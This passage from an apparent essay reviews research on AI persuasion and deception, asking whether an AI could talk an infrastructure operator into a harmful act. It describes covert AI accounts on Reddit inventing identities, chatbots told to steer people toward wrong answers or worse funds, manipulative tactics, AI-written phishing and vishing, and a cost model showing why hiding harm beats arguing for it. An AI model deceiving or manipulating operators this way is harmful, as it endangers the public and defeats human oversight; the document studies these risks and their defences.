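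An obvious objection is that nobody could lose more than £1, and it was money they had only just received. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ for large or recurring donations. The first petition experiment provides some evidence on this, because the researchers randomly varied the bonus from 50p to £4. When the bonus was £2 or £4, the AI conversation added about 12p to the average donation, or roughly 4% of the money available. The AI still had an influence at these higher amounts, but £4 is too little to show what people would do if they could lose their job.

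The objection doesn't affect the comparison with the canvassers, who asked for the same small sums. But the canvassers worked in text, where the AI's speed is an advantage, rather than on a doorstep. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and invited them to donate again. Neither the earlier conversations with the AI nor those with the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave this time.

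### When nobody pays people to listen

In both the petition and donation studies, researchers paid people to talk to the persuader. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that AI was most persuasive in long, information-dense conversations, and that it is unclear how far people would choose to have such conversations outside a survey.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. If 2% of people hear an argument and 10% of those people accept it, the persuader wins over 2 people in every 1,000. An experiment that pays people to listen measures acceptance but provides almost no information about how many people would receive the message outside the experiment.

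Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured the two steps together. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first had a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

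Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument.

The covert effect depends on how often the policy came up and on how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. The reason the effect was small hardly matters for estimating how such a chatbot would change its users' politics, but it matters a great deal for estimating its effect on an operator. If the effect was small because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, an assistant at a water plant would have many more opportunities to persuade, because operators would ask it about the plant every day. If it was small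 because people ignored or resisted the arguments, the finding is more reassuring.

The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* raises the idea that long contact with an AI could have large effects. In this experiment, eight weeks of regular access did not give the chatbot much influence over its users' politics, but that may not be long enough to form the kind of relationship the essay describes.

Hiding the purpose of a conversation could still help a persuader. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 policy questions chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them. The chatbot was less persuasive on all 60 questions for participants who first saw a notice that it intended to persuade them and its exact instructions. A simple label had only a small effect. In *Just the facts*, telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their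 minds did not detectably weaken its effect on their conspiracy beliefs. The results may differ because of the subject or how much each warning revealed.

In Kalla's experiment, the open conversation had by far the larger effect even though its purpose was plain. Getting someone to concentrate on the subject seems to help a persuader much more than secrecy does.

### Covert accounts on Reddit

Covert AI did much better in an experiment on Reddit. On the forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts reply to posts there without telling anyone. According to their summary of the study, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the system wrote 16 drafts for each post, a model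 chose the best one, and an account posted it after a delay.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. Replies written using personal details about the poster earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies based only on the post and 9% for replies from a model trained to imitate successful comments in the forum. Human replies earned one 3% of the time.

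These numbers probably overstate the AI's advantage. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If people who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. The human figure covers all direct replies, including careless ones, whereas the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts for each reply. The researchers made a fairer comparison with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments. The AI given personal details ranked in the 99th percentile, and in the 98th among those who had also earned at least 30 deltas. Personal details raised the success rate by only about one percentage point.

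The study had serious ethical failings. The posters had not consented to take part in research and did not know they were arguing with a machine. The researchers used another AI model to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The AI accounts also made up personal histories. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. Invented identities still appeared in the comments even though the university's ethics committee had approved the study and a researcher had reviewed every comment.

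The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after collecting their data, and the moderators told users the following month. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the draft paper was taken offline, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

The invented identities also make the results harder to interpret, because a poster might have given a delta either because the argument was good or because it seemed to come from someone with relevant experience. Jaidka and Ahmed could not tell which model had written each comment or which type of reply it was, so their analysis describes the accounts' tactics without showing which ones worked. The experiment is still closer to social engineering than most research on AI persuasion, because the persuader lied about who it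 was, but posters lost nothing by awarding a delta and gave the persuader no access to anything.

Kalla's chatbot and the Reddit accounts both had a hidden purpose, but their results were very different. The two studies measured different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the Reddit users had asked for counterarguments, while Kalla's participants were using the chatbot for something else.

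### Where are the effects in the real world?

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked as well in the world as in experiments, there should be signs of it by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. The evidence comes mainly from the 2026 US midterm elections and from foreign propaganda.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts for the midterms, and acknowledged that the adverts weren't very effective. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. If the adverts had been winning over voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Some campaigns also had AI chatbots text voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those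 who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

When few people reply, even a large effect on those who do adds little support overall. If that campaign had texted 10,000 people, about 170 would have replied. If the chatbot had then raised support among them by ten percentage points, as in a successful experiment, the campaign would have gained about 17 supporters, or 0.17% of the people it texted.

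On foreign propaganda, Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far propaganda spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Parts of this case are weak. The failure of an advert made with AI is little evidence about AI conversations. Election results also have many causes, and the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. A four-point polling error could easily hide a small gain from AI texting. OpenAI's reports cover operations it detected, and a successful covert operation might be less likely to appear in them. The Reddit accounts ran for four months, and *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that no forum user raised the concern that AI had written the accounts' comments.

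Others are more optimistic about AI texting. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that a growing number of campaigns were trying it and that early research suggested it could work. The systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, so campaigns may tolerate a low reply rate if each message is cheap enough. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimated that, once the cost of reaching people is included, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with AI, compared with about $100 with traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it would not change politics nearly as much as the experimental results might suggest.

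People also start political conversations with chatbots themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics, and that these conversations can shift their views. This influence would not show up as a successful campaign, because there would be no campaign. Kalla's result suggests that it would usually be small for any one policy, even if the chatbot's developer tried to influence users.

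Tadepalli's argument is also about present systems, and the 2026 midterms can't test Linch's worry about future ones.

The evidence supports Tadepalli on the main point that nobody has shown a large effect on the public outside experiments. It doesn't rule out modest effects, and it doesn't show how an operator would respond. Persuading 17 people in 10,000 would hardly affect an election, but persuading a single operator might be enough to cause an accident. The 17 can be any of the 10,000, though, while someone trying to get into a particular water plant has to persuade one of the few people who work there.

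### Which setting an operator is in

An AI contacting an operator from outside has some of the same problems as a campaign texting a voter. The operator can ignore the message, and may never see it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that authentication and verification systems control access to many of the channels through which an AI might reach people. A failed attempt also has worse consequences for the AI than for a campaign, because an operator who receives a suspicious request may report it and put colleagues on guard, while a voter just deletes an unwelcome text.

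The outsider would also be a stranger to the operator. The AI outperformed human experts in conversations between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it may not outperform human persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. An operator with doubts can turn to colleagues and supervisors, who have that advantage. The outsider could try to gain the operator's trust by impersonating one of them, but its success would then depend more on deception than on the quality of its arguments.

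Campaigns have difficulty getting people's attention, but this problem doesn't arise with an operator who uses an AI assistant every day. She starts the conversation herself, on the subject that matters, because she wants an answer.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports experiments in which people ranked options with help from an AI that had been assigned its own ranking. When the AI personalised its conversation, participants reconsidered more often and ended up closer to its ranking, even though it had no new evidence to offer. Their ratings of the AI did not detectably change, except that they felt more influenced when it drew on their personal context. A developer who relied on quality ratings could therefore miss a change in how strongly an assistant was steering people. Personal information added very little in the 2025 British experiments, but those measured opinions on public issues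 rather than decisions people were making with the AI's help, so the two results may not conflict.

In Kalla's experiment, too, people used a chatbot for their own purposes over many weeks, and it influenced them only slightly. But the chatbot was arguing against a political view they already held. An operator who asks an assistant why the pressure in a pipe is rising may have no view yet. She may notice a wrong answer if she knows the pipe well, but otherwise the assistant can influence what she does next without having to change her mind.

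## Persuading people who lose if they are wrong

Several studies of AI persuasion involve "incentivised" humans, but the incentives usually went to the human persuaders rather than the people being persuaded. In the contest with human experts, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues paid each debater an average of about £159 in bonuses for individual conversations, on top of the prizes, but the people the debaters talked to had little or nothing to lose by agreeing.

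A water plant operator targeted by AI persuasion is also the one who loses if she is wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that some persuasion tests only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, and that in others people could lose no more than a small bonus. They argued that such tests don't necessarily show whether an AI could get someone to do something dangerous. They also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, treats that prediction as already false or soon to be.

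Three teams have since published experiments in which the target could lose money by listening to the AI.

### Paid to answer correctly

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025, often cited as Schoenegger and colleagues) paid people for correct answers in an online quiz. In the first experiment, 888 people each answered ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some worked alone, while the others chatted by text with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid for steering them to a particular answer. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

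The researchers warned quiz takers that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, and banned them from searching the web. A second experiment used the model DeepSeek v3 and a somewhat different set of questions.

| Persuader | Correct answers when working alone | When steered towards the right answer | When steered towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
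| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

When Claude argued for wrong answers, it lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, about twice the 7.8-point drop caused by the paid humans. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer Claude promoted 46% of the time, but people working alone also got about 30% of the questions wrong, so the 46% figure overstates Claude's influence.

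The AI's advantage over humans depended on the model. On the question types used in both experiments, DeepSeek misled people more often than the human persuaders had, but it was not detectably better at leading them to the right answer. This comparison is less reliable than the one for Claude because the second experiment had no human persuaders of its own.

Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed it about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, and the lead shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, the rate at which they followed Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The rate for human persuaders barely changed in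 the same situation.

Liu and colleagues infer that people learned to distrust the AI after seeing it confidently defend a mistake. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and Claude's messages were also more repetitive than the humans', which may have put people off. If this explanation is right, an operator who catches her assistant in an error will probably be harder to mislead afterwards, though she would have few chances to catch an assistant that is nearly always right.

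The researchers also suggested that Claude succeeded partly because it used words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". Hackenburg and colleagues checked this in their own contest and found that the AI beat its human rivals while using fewer such words. A confident tone is therefore unlikely to be the general explanation.

### Two funds, one of them always worse

In the quiz, people who answered wrongly lost a chance of a reward. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) set up an investment choice in which the wrong option left people with less money whatever the market did.

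Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six rounds and decided how much to put into an index fund. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. Participants then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value.

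Suppose someone invests all 100 units each round. Before any growth, and after both fees, each payment is worth:

First provider: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 units

Second provider: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 units

Both funds grow or shrink at the same rate, so the second provider is better for this person however the market performs. For anyone investing 66 units or fewer, the first provider is always better. An adviser who promotes the worse fund can't defend it as a matter of taste or risk tolerance.

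Among participants who got no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Other participants got advice from a chatbot or a person, each randomly assigned a fund to promote.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
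| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot with no stated owner raised good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut them by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which picked the better fund 99% of the time in a separate test where the researchers simply asked it to, so the bad advice came from the instruction to promote a particular fund, not from poor arithmetic. Greubel and colleagues gave the model no persuasion techniques. Investors most often sent it just one message, so the effect did not need a long conversation.

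Investors with the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. This made no detectable difference, but it was a weak warning because the investors did not know which fund earned the bonus or how large it was.

The professional advisers came closest to matching the AI. When they promoted the worse fund, the gap between them and the two chatbots combined was under four points and could easily have been due to chance. Only 200 investors spoke to a professional, and the researchers relied on the advisers' own descriptions of their jobs.

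Bad advice also swayed people who usually chose well. Among those who invested at least 67 units a round, 87.7% picked the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suspect that many of them were choosing the fund with the lower percentage fee, a rule of thumb that happened to give the right answer for that group. Someone who relies on a rule of thumb may struggle to answer an adviser who offers a plausible reason to break it. An operator who understands why a safety limit exists should be harder to talk into exceeding it than one who has only memorised the number.

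The investors also hardly noticed when the advice was bad. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the first chatbot at 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

### Policies, investments and supplements

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tested whether results like these carry over from one topic to another. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two nutritional supplements, and gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards that favoured one side.

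Both versions of Gemini had a hidden goal. The researchers told one to pursue it with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and told the other not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

Afterwards, participants could back their opinion with money. In the UK policy experiment, they could donate some or all of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. In the investment experiment, they could keep an extra £1 or put it into the strategy they had just chosen, where it might double or lose half its value. In the health experiment, they could give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

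The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts of participants. The rows on switching sides include only people who initially disagreed with the opinion the cards or the AI promoted, and the rows on money include everyone.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
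| Investment: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: invested the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The cards were also one-sided, so the table shows only what the AI added to the effect of persuasive reading material. That addition was large for opinions about policies and investments but much smaller for spending. The increase in spending was statistically significant only for investments, and even that result is hard to interpret because people put the bonus into their own final strategy. Someone who rejected the AI's advice but became more confident would therefore count as a success for the AI.

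The health results were weaker, perhaps because Gemini's safeguards made it cautious about medical subjects. Participants in the health experiment found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. The cards were also unusually persuasive in that experiment, which left the AI less room to improve on them.

Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies about policy when the researchers asked for them, and in 8.8% when they didn't. It was about equally successful on policy either way. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, although Gemini may have used those appeals more on people who were already resisting. Frightening an operator or making her feel guilty may therefore not help persuade her, but the researchers did not test tactics on anyone in a real position of responsibility.

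Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Because results from members of the public varied this much between countries, they are an uncertain guide to how a trained operator would respond to a request at work.

### How much the targets stood to lose

These experiments answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection by showing that an AI can talk people into a worse choice even when they would earn more from the better one, but the amounts at stake were tiny. Under Greubel and colleagues' payment formula, with average market growth, someone who invests all 100 units each round earns about £2.54 from the better fund and £2.48 from the worse one, so following the chatbot's bad advice cost that person 6p. Nobody in that experiment could have lost more than about 13p by choosing the wrong fund, and nobody in DeepMind's UK investment experiment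 could lose more than 50p.

Working out which fund was better would have taken most people at least a minute or two. Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary online workers £12 an hour, and at that rate 6p is less than 20 seconds' pay. Taking the chatbot's word was therefore a reasonable use of time, even for someone who suspected it might be wrong, but an operator has far more to gain from checking.

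The participants who followed bad advice also thought they were choosing what was best for them. The quiz and fund experiments therefore show that an AI can mislead people about what is in their interest, but not that it can persuade them to knowingly act against it. The donation studies come closer to showing this, but many people are happy to give a few pence to charity.

Even for small losses, the evidence is mixed on the prediction that AI won't outdo trained humans at this kind of persuasion. AI raised far more in donations than professional canvassers did, but it was not reliably better than financial advisers at selling the worse fund. These experiments provide no evidence either way about large losses, so it is too early to call the prediction false. Researchers can't ethically let participants lose their homes or careers, and DeepMind's team says it kept any harm in its experiments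 slight mainly for ethical reasons.

### The arithmetic of a costly mistake

A simple model can show how a large loss might change the decision. Suppose a person complies with a request only if

gain > believed chance of harm × loss

The gain is what the person gets by complying, and the loss is what they would suffer if harm followed. The expected loss is the loss multiplied by the chance of harm.

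Imagine that switching off an alarm would save an operator £100 worth of time and trouble. If it led to an accident, she would put her loss at £500,000, counting her career, any legal penalty and the weight she gives to other people's injuries. She complies only if she believes the chance of harm is below

£100 ÷ £500,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

That is one chance in 5,000. Her decision depends on what she believes, which may be very different from the real danger.

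| What she believes about the alarm | Believed chance of harm | Expected loss | Does she comply for £100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is protecting people now | 50% | £250,000 | No |
| It is protecting people, but the AI has made a strong case for switching it off | 30% | £150,000 | No |
| It probably won't be needed today | 1% | £5,000 | No |
| It is already out of use | 0.001% | £5 | Yes |

In the second row, the AI has lowered her estimate by 20 percentage points, about as much as the most successful chatbots moved opinion in the political experiments, but her expected loss is still 1,500 times her gain. To persuade her by argument alone, the AI would have to lower her estimate from 50% to below 0.02%, a 2,500-fold reduction, even though she understands the alarm well. Otherwise it would have to offer her far more than £100 or convince her that she would lose very little in an accident.

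In the last row, someone has deceived her into thinking that the alarm is disconnected. She sees almost no danger, so even a small gain is enough to persuade her, and nobody has to argue that the danger is worth accepting. This is why hiding the harm is easier than arguing for it. The advantage of hiding it grows with the size of the possible loss, because she will knowingly accept less chance of harm when she has more to lose.

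Hiding the harm can still be difficult. She would refuse if she thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that something was wrong, so the deception has to leave almost no doubt in someone trained to notice abnormal requests. She can also check by phone, and if a call that would reveal the danger takes £5 worth of her time, it is worth making whenever the chance of harm is above one in 100,000. Nobody can sense a chance that small, which is a good reason for procedures to require the call every time instead of leaving it to the operator's judgement.

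The same model explains why the fund experiment favoured the chatbot so much. An investor who thought the advice had a 50% chance of being wrong had an expected loss of only 3p, and avoiding the arithmetic was probably worth more than that to her.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, anyone who refuses would comply for a large enough payment. But someone with a strong sense of duty may refuse to endanger the public however much she is offered, and a higher offer might only make her more suspicious. Her sense of duty can also help the persuader if she believes she must comply to keep the plant running.

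Fear can similarly push an operator either way. She may refuse a harmless request because she is anxious, or comply with a harmful one because she is afraid of what will happen if she refuses. Suppose she believes there is a 1% chance that leaving the alarm on will cost her £1 million. The expected cost of refusing is then £10,000, so the chance of harm she will accept by complying rises from 0.02% to about 2%. A false belief about the danger of refusing could therefore matter as much as one about the danger of complying.

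An operator's loyalties affect what she counts as a gain or a loss. If she is close to her colleagues, she may care more about their safety than about her own career. If she hates the company, she might see damage to it as a gain, and the £500,000 figure would be far too high in her case.

People also rarely calculate like this. They tend to sort requests into safe and unsafe, so 0.02% is not a prediction of when a real operator would give in. If a request looks like one she has safely carried out a hundred times, she may never consider how likely it is to cause harm.

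## Professionals deceived about what they are doing

A deceived operator keeps her values and her loyalty to her employer, but she acts on a false belief about who is asking or what the action will do. As in the cost model, she therefore sees almost no reason to refuse.

A false belief about who is giving an instruction can also lead to a false belief about what the action does. An operator who thinks an instruction comes from the chief engineer may conclude that a risky-looking action is safe, because the chief engineer would know. Researchers tested this most directly in hospitals, where they telephoned nurses and ordered them to give a patient too much of a drug.

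### Two experiments with nurses

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published the first experiment in 1966. As Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes it, a researcher posing as a doctor telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. The nurses had never met the doctor, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow telephone orders for medication. Even so, 21 of the 22 moved to give it. The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any reached a patient.

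In interviews soon afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed, but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed if a nurse refused. Breaking the rule against telephone orders was so common that such an order no longer seemed like a warning sign.

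Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do, and 31 said they would refuse. The contrast with what the tested nurses did is a good reason not to rely on professionals' confidence that they would refuse. It doesn't measure how badly nurses misjudge themselves, because the people surveyed were a different group, mostly students, and were not being pressed by an impatient doctor on the phone.

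In 1977, Rank and Jacobson reported a similar experiment in which they had changed three of the conditions. Only two of the 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose.

| | Hofling, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed caller | A doctor the nurses had never met | A real doctor whose name they knew |
| Drug | Unfamiliar | Familiar (Valium) |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Nurses could consult them freely |
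| Moved to give the overdose | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Both samples are small, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large. By a standard calculation, Hofling's result is consistent with a true rate between about 77% and almost 100%, and Rank and Jacobson's with a true rate between about 1% and 35%.

Three things changed at once, so the experiments can't show which mattered. The use of a known doctor's name is the least likely explanation, since it should, if anything, make the order easier to trust. Nurses who know what too much Valium does can recognise the danger whoever is calling, and those who are unsure can ask someone other than the caller. Nursing may also have changed in the 11 years between the experiments.

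Having colleagues nearby does not always prevent a mistake, because sometimes none of them is willing to object. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues, in which 48 hospital teams treated a simulated child in an emergency. A senior doctor who was secretly working with the researchers gave an incorrect order for a heart drug, and 24 of the teams followed it. The teams that followed it were less likely to have members who challenged the decision effectively. In another simulation, 21 of 59 students training for health professions did not directly challenge a senior doctor who persisted with a failing procedure.

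An operator asked to silence an alarm she has used for ten years is much like Rank and Jacobson's nurses. If she is alone on a night shift and is asked to install an update whose effects she can't see, she is closer to Hofling's nurses. Her general training may therefore matter less than whether she understands the particular request and has someone to ask about it.

The callers in both nurse experiments were human, so the results show how easily professionals can be deceived under different conditions, but not whether an AI could deceive them.

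### Deceptive emails at work

Much larger experiments have tested phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link, give up a password or run harmful software. UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare organisation, sent its staff a simulated phishing email about once a month for eight months in 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the responses of 19,789 employees in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). The employees included doctors, nurses and office staff, who knew that such tests took place but not when.

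In the first month, 9.7% of the employees clicked the link. By the end of the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, so many people who avoided the early emails fell for a later one. The share of recipients who were fooled depended heavily on the message, ranging from 1.8% to 30.8% across the ten emails. The organisation had set its email filters to let the tests through, so these rates are for messages that reach an inbox.

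The experiment recorded only clicks. A click alone can infect a computer, but an attacker often needs the target to enter a password as well. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) uses data on both steps from a large research university, which sent 192,840 simulated phishing emails to 19,341 academics and other staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked the link in 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6% as suspicious. In the campaigns that recorded whether they also submitted login details, they did so in 3.0% of cases.

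An attacker may need only one employee to make a mistake. Suppose that 20 people at a water company each receive one such email, that they respond at the same rates as the university's staff, and that each decides independently. If p is the chance that one person does something, the chance that at least one of the 20 does it is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

| Response | Chance for one person | Chance that at least one of 20 does it |
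|---|---|---|
| Clicks the link | 12.5% | 93% |
| Gives login details | 3.0% | 46% |
| Reports the email | 5.6% | 69% |

Someone in the group is more likely to report the email than to give away a password, although the report might come too late to stop the attacker. The 46% is not the chance of losing control of the plant, because an office email password doesn't normally let someone operate a pump. How far the password would get the attacker depends on the plant's other checks.

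The phishing experiments had far larger samples than the nurse experiments, and they also tested real employees at work who did not know which messages were tests. But clicking a link takes a second and seems harmless, while Hofling's nurses had to fetch a drug whose label gave the correct dose and take it to a patient. An employee who clicks carelessly might be much more careful with a request to change how dangerous equipment runs. The click rates are a reasonable guide to how often an attacker could get into an office computer, but a poor one to how often an operator would carry out a harmful instruction.

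### How little training helps

UC San Diego Health also used its emails to test training, randomly assigning employees to five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training page whenever they clicked a phishing link, and the comparison group saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was just 1.7 percentage points lower than the comparison group's. Choosing a different email could change the failure rate by as much as 29 points.

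Staff also had to take a yearly security course, but Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and whether they clicked. The training pages may have done so little partly because few people read them. More than half of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

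Other large studies are just as discouraging. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training people after they clicked did not make them more resistant and could make them more susceptible. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, reached a similar conclusion after studying 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm.

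At the university, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking on one email and seeing the training page made an employee between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. They suggest that making a mistake without consequences may embolden people. But everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the page from that of the click.

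*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result. At an organisation with more than 1,300 employees, susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months of continuous training. But the entire workforce took part, so there was no comparison group, and the fall could have come from later emails being easier to spot. Two of the emails in the UC San Diego Health experiment fooled 18.6% and 9.0% of recipients. An employer that sent the first in January and the second in August would also record a 52% fall, even if nobody had learned anything.

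Reminding people of the danger may be the useful part of training. According to Ho and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up to the study by Lain and colleagues, found that training slightly reduced failures, but no more than emails that only warned people of the consequences of failing another test. Warnings attached to suspicious emails, which people see at the moment they have to decide, worked well in the earlier study. Asking employees to report anything suspicious also worked well. It needs only a few employees to be alert, and it quickly exposed new phishing campaigns and remained practical over a long period.

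Training operators may still help. Operators spend months learning how a plant behaves, which is very different from seeing a web page that most people close within ten seconds. Rank and Jacobson's nurses probably refused partly because they knew the drug. But the phishing studies suggest that yearly training in being suspicious will not protect operators much when a request looks normal.

### When an AI writes the message

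These studies were mainly about training, so they don't show whether AI makes deception more successful. Other studies have compared messages written by AI and by people, mostly in spear phishing, where the attacker tailors each message to its target.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), one of the best-known comparisons of AI and human phishing emails, divided 101 participants into four groups. Among those who received a generic phishing email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI produced without help, and 56% for AI emails that a person could edit. The AI matched the experts, but with so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference in either direction.

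The wider evidence is mixed. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of security research, cites a 2024 study in which AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside an organisation did as well as those by communications professionals. *SoK* (2025), a review of AI-generated phishing, includes research in which human-written emails were more effective. Some experiments are very small. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a pilot study comparing text messages by GPT-4 with messages by people, had 25 targets.

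Newer research often doesn't measure what people do. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), AI-written emails scored higher than real phishing emails that people had reported, but the judges were AI models, so the scores don't measure how many people would comply. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people how convincing they found AI-written messages and what they would do if they received one. This method has the same weakness as Hofling's questionnaire, in which nearly all the nurses said they would refuse.

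At most, these studies support the claim that by 2024 an AI could write a deceptive email about as well as a skilled person. Models have improved greatly since then, so today's may be better, but it would take a large field experiment to show a clear advantage over human experts.

The AI's advantage may be smaller here than in political debates, where its lead over expert humans disappeared when researchers limited the length and speed of its messages. An email is a single short message, and the recipient never sees how long it took to write, so speed gives the AI little advantage with any one target.

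Speed makes it cheaper to reach many targets. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* notes that human experts would cost far more to use on a large audience. This is a serious problem for a bank with millions of customers, but a water plant has only a few operators, and a well-funded attacker could already pay an expert to write to each of them. The main change for the plant is that people without that money or skill can now try too, so it should expect more attempts even if each one is no more likely to succeed.

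### When an AI makes the call

Hofling's caller was human. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested whether an AI could make this kind of call. They recruited 240 people online to play an employee of a fictitious company and gave them made-up information, some of it sensitive. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then called them and tried to get them to reveal the sensitive part.

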